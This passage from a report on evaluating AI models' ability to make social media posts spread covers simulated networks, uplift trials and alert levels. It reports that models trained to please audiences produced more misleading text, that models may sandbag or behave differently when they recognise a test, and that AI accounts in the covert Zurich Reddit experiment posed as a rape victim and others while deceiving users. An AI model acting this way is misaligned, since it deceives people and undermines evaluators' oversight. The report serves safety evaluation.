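Evaluators should record what the posts say as well as how far they spread, because a model that gains reach only by making things up needs different safeguards from one that gains reach by being funny. In nine of the ten cases that El and Zou measured, models produced harmful or misleading text more often after being trained to win over simulated audiences.

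Evaluators can use real or simulated readers. *VIRENA* (2026) describes a research platform that copies the look of six social media and messaging services and lets several people and AI agents interact in real time. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity* (2026), people recruited to try a new app called Spark Social thought the other accounts belonged to real users, but language models ran them. Such an app can measure whether a person shares a post, but not how the post would spread among people, because the share reaches only bots. Even if every user is real, a cascade can't be larger than the network, so a test with 500 people can't produce a cascade of 5,000.

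*IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulator that can run whole influence campaigns with AI agents. The paper recommends the simulator for exploring threats and practising defences, and does not claim that success in it would carry over to real platforms. A developer could also use the simulator to try a closed-loop test cheaply before paying for human readers.

Evaluators need to calibrate a simulated network against real data before using its results to make a decision about an AI model. They could set its sharing rates using one set of real posts and then test it on another. The simulation should reproduce the average cascade size, the frequency of large cascades, and which post in each matched pair spread further. The matched pairs are needed because a simulation could produce the right number of large cascades from the wrong posts.

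*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a technology forum, starting with 50 agents and using real records of activity. Those records did not show who had read something without posting, so the rates of reading and searching were guesses. This gap is serious for virality, because estimating the chance that a reader shares a post requires knowing how many people read it and did nothing.

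Even good data from a test app may not show how people behave on a real network. *Outer Limits* (2026) argues that people decide how to react to content partly by thinking about who will see their reaction. A participant might share a crude joke with strangers in a test app but never with colleagues on a real network. The paper proposes changing content within Reddit's own interface, which keeps the real social setting.

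### Working with and without the model

The uplift test comes closest to answering the question that matters for safety, which is what a person could do with the model that they couldn't do before. Researchers would recruit novices and social media professionals and randomly give half of each group access to the model. Every participant would have two weeks to promote the same harmless cause from a new account, with access to ordinary tools such as search engines and editing software.

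Evaluators should report results for novices and professionals separately, because a combined average could hide a gain in either group. A large gain for novices means that many more people can do what once took a professional, while a gain for professionals means that the model can exceed current human skill. Adding a group that uses an older public model would show how much of the gain is new.

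Each group would need 91 participants to detect a doubling, under the same assumptions as for accounts, with 20 posts per person and half of the variance due to differences between people. Four groups would need 364, which is expensive but feasible. Participants should also record their hours, because a model that cuts the work from two weeks to a day makes a campaign much cheaper even if reach is unchanged.

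Nobody appears to have published an uplift trial for social media posts. Meta's field test of its ad-writing model is the closest, but it had no group without AI. Anthropic already runs uplift trials in biology, including one in which participants write a virology protocol, so developers know how to organise this kind of test.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test measures what a model did under particular conditions, so it may understate what a determined user could get from the model. One reason is that the model may refuse some tasks. It is unlikely to refuse to promote a museum, but it might refuse to run ten accounts for that purpose, so the closed-loop and uplift tests should use a helpful-only version as well as the released one. The helpful-only results show what the model can do, and comparing them with the released version's results shows how much the safeguards help.

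Effort makes a larger difference in forecasting. Qwen3 8B became accurate on headlines only after fine-tuning, so a developer that tested it without fine-tuning would have concluded that it had almost no ability. Testers should provide examples of successful posts, let the model write many drafts, and fine-tune it on engagement data if customers or anyone who stole the model could do the same. They should also report scores for several levels of effort, since a score still rising at the highest level is probably not the model's limit.

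*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. A model might also underperform deliberately, which safety researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning is a partial check, because a model that suddenly improves after a little training may already have had the ability.

Models that recognise a test could distort results in either direction. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, notes that such models might behave more safely because of their training, or with less restraint because nothing real is at stake. Tests of harmless posts are harder to recognise than a mock platform with invented users, since writing a lively post about a museum looks like ordinary marketing work. Evaluators could run the same task with and without obvious signs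 of a test and compare the scores. Anthropic has also tried to measure test awareness that a model doesn't express, and to suppress the internal representations associated with it.

### The University of Zurich experiment

The most realistic test would publish AI-written posts on a live platform without telling anyone. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a similar test between November 2024 and March 2025, but measured persuasion rather than spread. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

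In the abstract *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), researchers describe three kinds of AI reply, which they assigned to posts at random. The first kind came from models that saw only the post. The second came from models that also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts. The third came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament.

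| Replies | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with a personal profile | 18% |
| AI, with the post only | 17% |
| AI, fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% |
| People | 3% |

The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison between the AI methods. The researchers did not assign posts at random to a human or an AI, and the human figure includes hasty replies from anyone who joined in. They also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments, and the AI replies that used personal profiles ranked in the 99th percentile of this group. But those users chose which posts to answer. The researchers also left out 583 of the experiment's 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, leaving those posts out made the AI look more persuasive.

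Reddit, the moderators and the users did not know about the experiment. The AI accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of them and referred to an identity of the person it was answering in 46%. The researchers had read every comment before posting it, so human review did not prevent this.

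The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a spokesperson said this advice was not binding. The instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the group decided not to publish its results. SWI swissinfo.ch reported concerns that the profiling had broken data protection law.

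The university argued that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The bioethicist Samia Hurst explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research without consent can be acceptable if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would work, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must also tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In an established community, researchers need permission from whoever is responsible for it, which on Reddit means the moderators.

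These conditions would be even harder to meet in a secret virality test. A successful post spreads beyond the people the researchers chose, through private messages and screenshots, and nobody could find everyone it reached to explain the experiment or let them opt out. The test would also do the most harm when the model was most capable.

Researchers can do much of this work without experimenting on people who haven't consented. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so consent doesn't require revealing every detail. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information and still tested covert persuasion for eight weeks. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView have helped with other studies and say they are happy to provide data to researchers who ask first.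 OpenAI tested its models on posts downloaded from the community and did not experiment on the community's members.

Asking for consent makes a study somewhat less realistic, since people who know they are in a study may share more carefully. That is a reason to treat the results as estimates and compare them with platforms' records of ordinary posts, but it does not justify secretly testing falsehoods on the public.

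### When a benchmark becomes a training set

A good virality test could help the people it is meant to guard against. Its thousands of matched posts, with their results, would be ideal data for training a model to score posts. Even very small models forecast well after fine-tuning, so a group with few resources could make good use of the data if it leaked. A closed-loop test network is riskier still, because a spammer could use it to train a generator directly.

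Companies might also train models to score well on the evaluation for commercial reasons. Advertisers would pay for a model at the top of a virality leaderboard, and its developer could advertise the high score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training on user feedback as one way AI content could become more persuasive. A public virality score would encourage that kind of training.

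Evaluators could publish the method, the sample sizes and broad results while keeping recent posts, their outcomes and the test network private. They could also replace the posts regularly and limit how often a developer submits a model, since developers could learn from repeated scores what the test rewards. Independent researchers would need supervised access, because otherwise nobody could check the developer's claims. Older data poses less of a problem because some of it, such as the Upworthy archive, is already public, and withholding it would achieve nothing.

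Releasing test materials is riskier for some tests than for others. Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat its manipulation studies, as King explains, but anyone who reuses them has to recruit new participants. With a file of labelled posts, by contrast, someone can train a scorer many times at almost no cost. The Singapore Consensus makes a related distinction between information about dangerous capabilities, which developers have a shared interest in exchanging, and methods for drawing out more of those capabilities, which may be too sensitive to share.

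### From scores to safeguards

The consequences of each test result need to be agreed in advance, or developers could explain the results away. The alert levels below are proposed for use within the harmful manipulation category.

| Alert level | Result that triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | No clear gain over simple models, professionals or earlier AI | Repeat the forecasting test for each major model |
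| Watch | 63% accuracy on ordinary matched posts, or a clear gain over professionals | Run the generation and closed-loop tests, and monitor accounts that produce posts in bulk |
| Elevated | Twice the professionals' reach, or gains that continue for many rounds with new readers | Run the uplift test, limit automated posting and warn platforms |
| High | Novices with new accounts get ten times the reach they get without the model, on at least two networks | Don't release the weights, and allow automated posting only for verified customers |

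The numbers are reasoned judgements. If one standard deviation of reach is a factor of ten, doubling the reach of a median post moves it only to about the 62nd percentile of all posts. Multiplying its reach by ten moves it to the 84th, which would give people without an audience an advantage that few have now. Requiring two networks reduces the chance that a model passes only because it has learned the quirks of one test.

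A model should also move up a level if its gain in reach is smaller but it is unusually persuasive. Tripling reach and being 1.5 times as persuasive could multiply its total influence by 4.5, if the extra readers were as open to persuasion as the others.

Developers should apply the levels to the upper end of the confidence interval. Otherwise a developer could stay at the routine level by running tests too small to detect a gain. A test with 173 posts per arm and no measured difference can rule out a doubling, but not a gain of 50%. A developer that couldn't rule out a doubling would have to run a larger test or adopt the safeguards for the elevated level.

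### What platforms would have to share

Outside evaluators can design all four tests but can't calibrate them well without platforms' help. As *VIRENA* points out, major platforms have restricted access to their data and to the software interfaces that researchers used to collect it. For a virality evaluation, the most useful records would be:

- view counts for a random sample of all posts, including those that nobody shared and those the platform later removed;
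- the share of each post's views that came from followers, reshares and recommendations;
- the timing of views and shares, so that evaluators can separate forecasts made before posting from forecasts that use early reactions;
- results of past experiments in which the platform showed different versions of a post to random groups.

Platforms could provide most of this as totals, without names or private messages. If even the totals might identify someone, evaluators could send their analysis to the platform to run and receive only the results. An independent auditor would need to check a sample, because a platform that also sells AI models has an interest in how they score.

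Platforms could also offer a panel of users who agree to see test posts, labeled if necessary, and randomly assign those users to different versions. This would solve the main problem with browser plug-ins, because the platform could track shares within the panel and keep the posts from spreading outside it. A panel of 100,000 users could detect much smaller gains than a university's test network and allow much larger cascades. Meta and the owner of X could build one to test their own models without waiting for anyone else's data.
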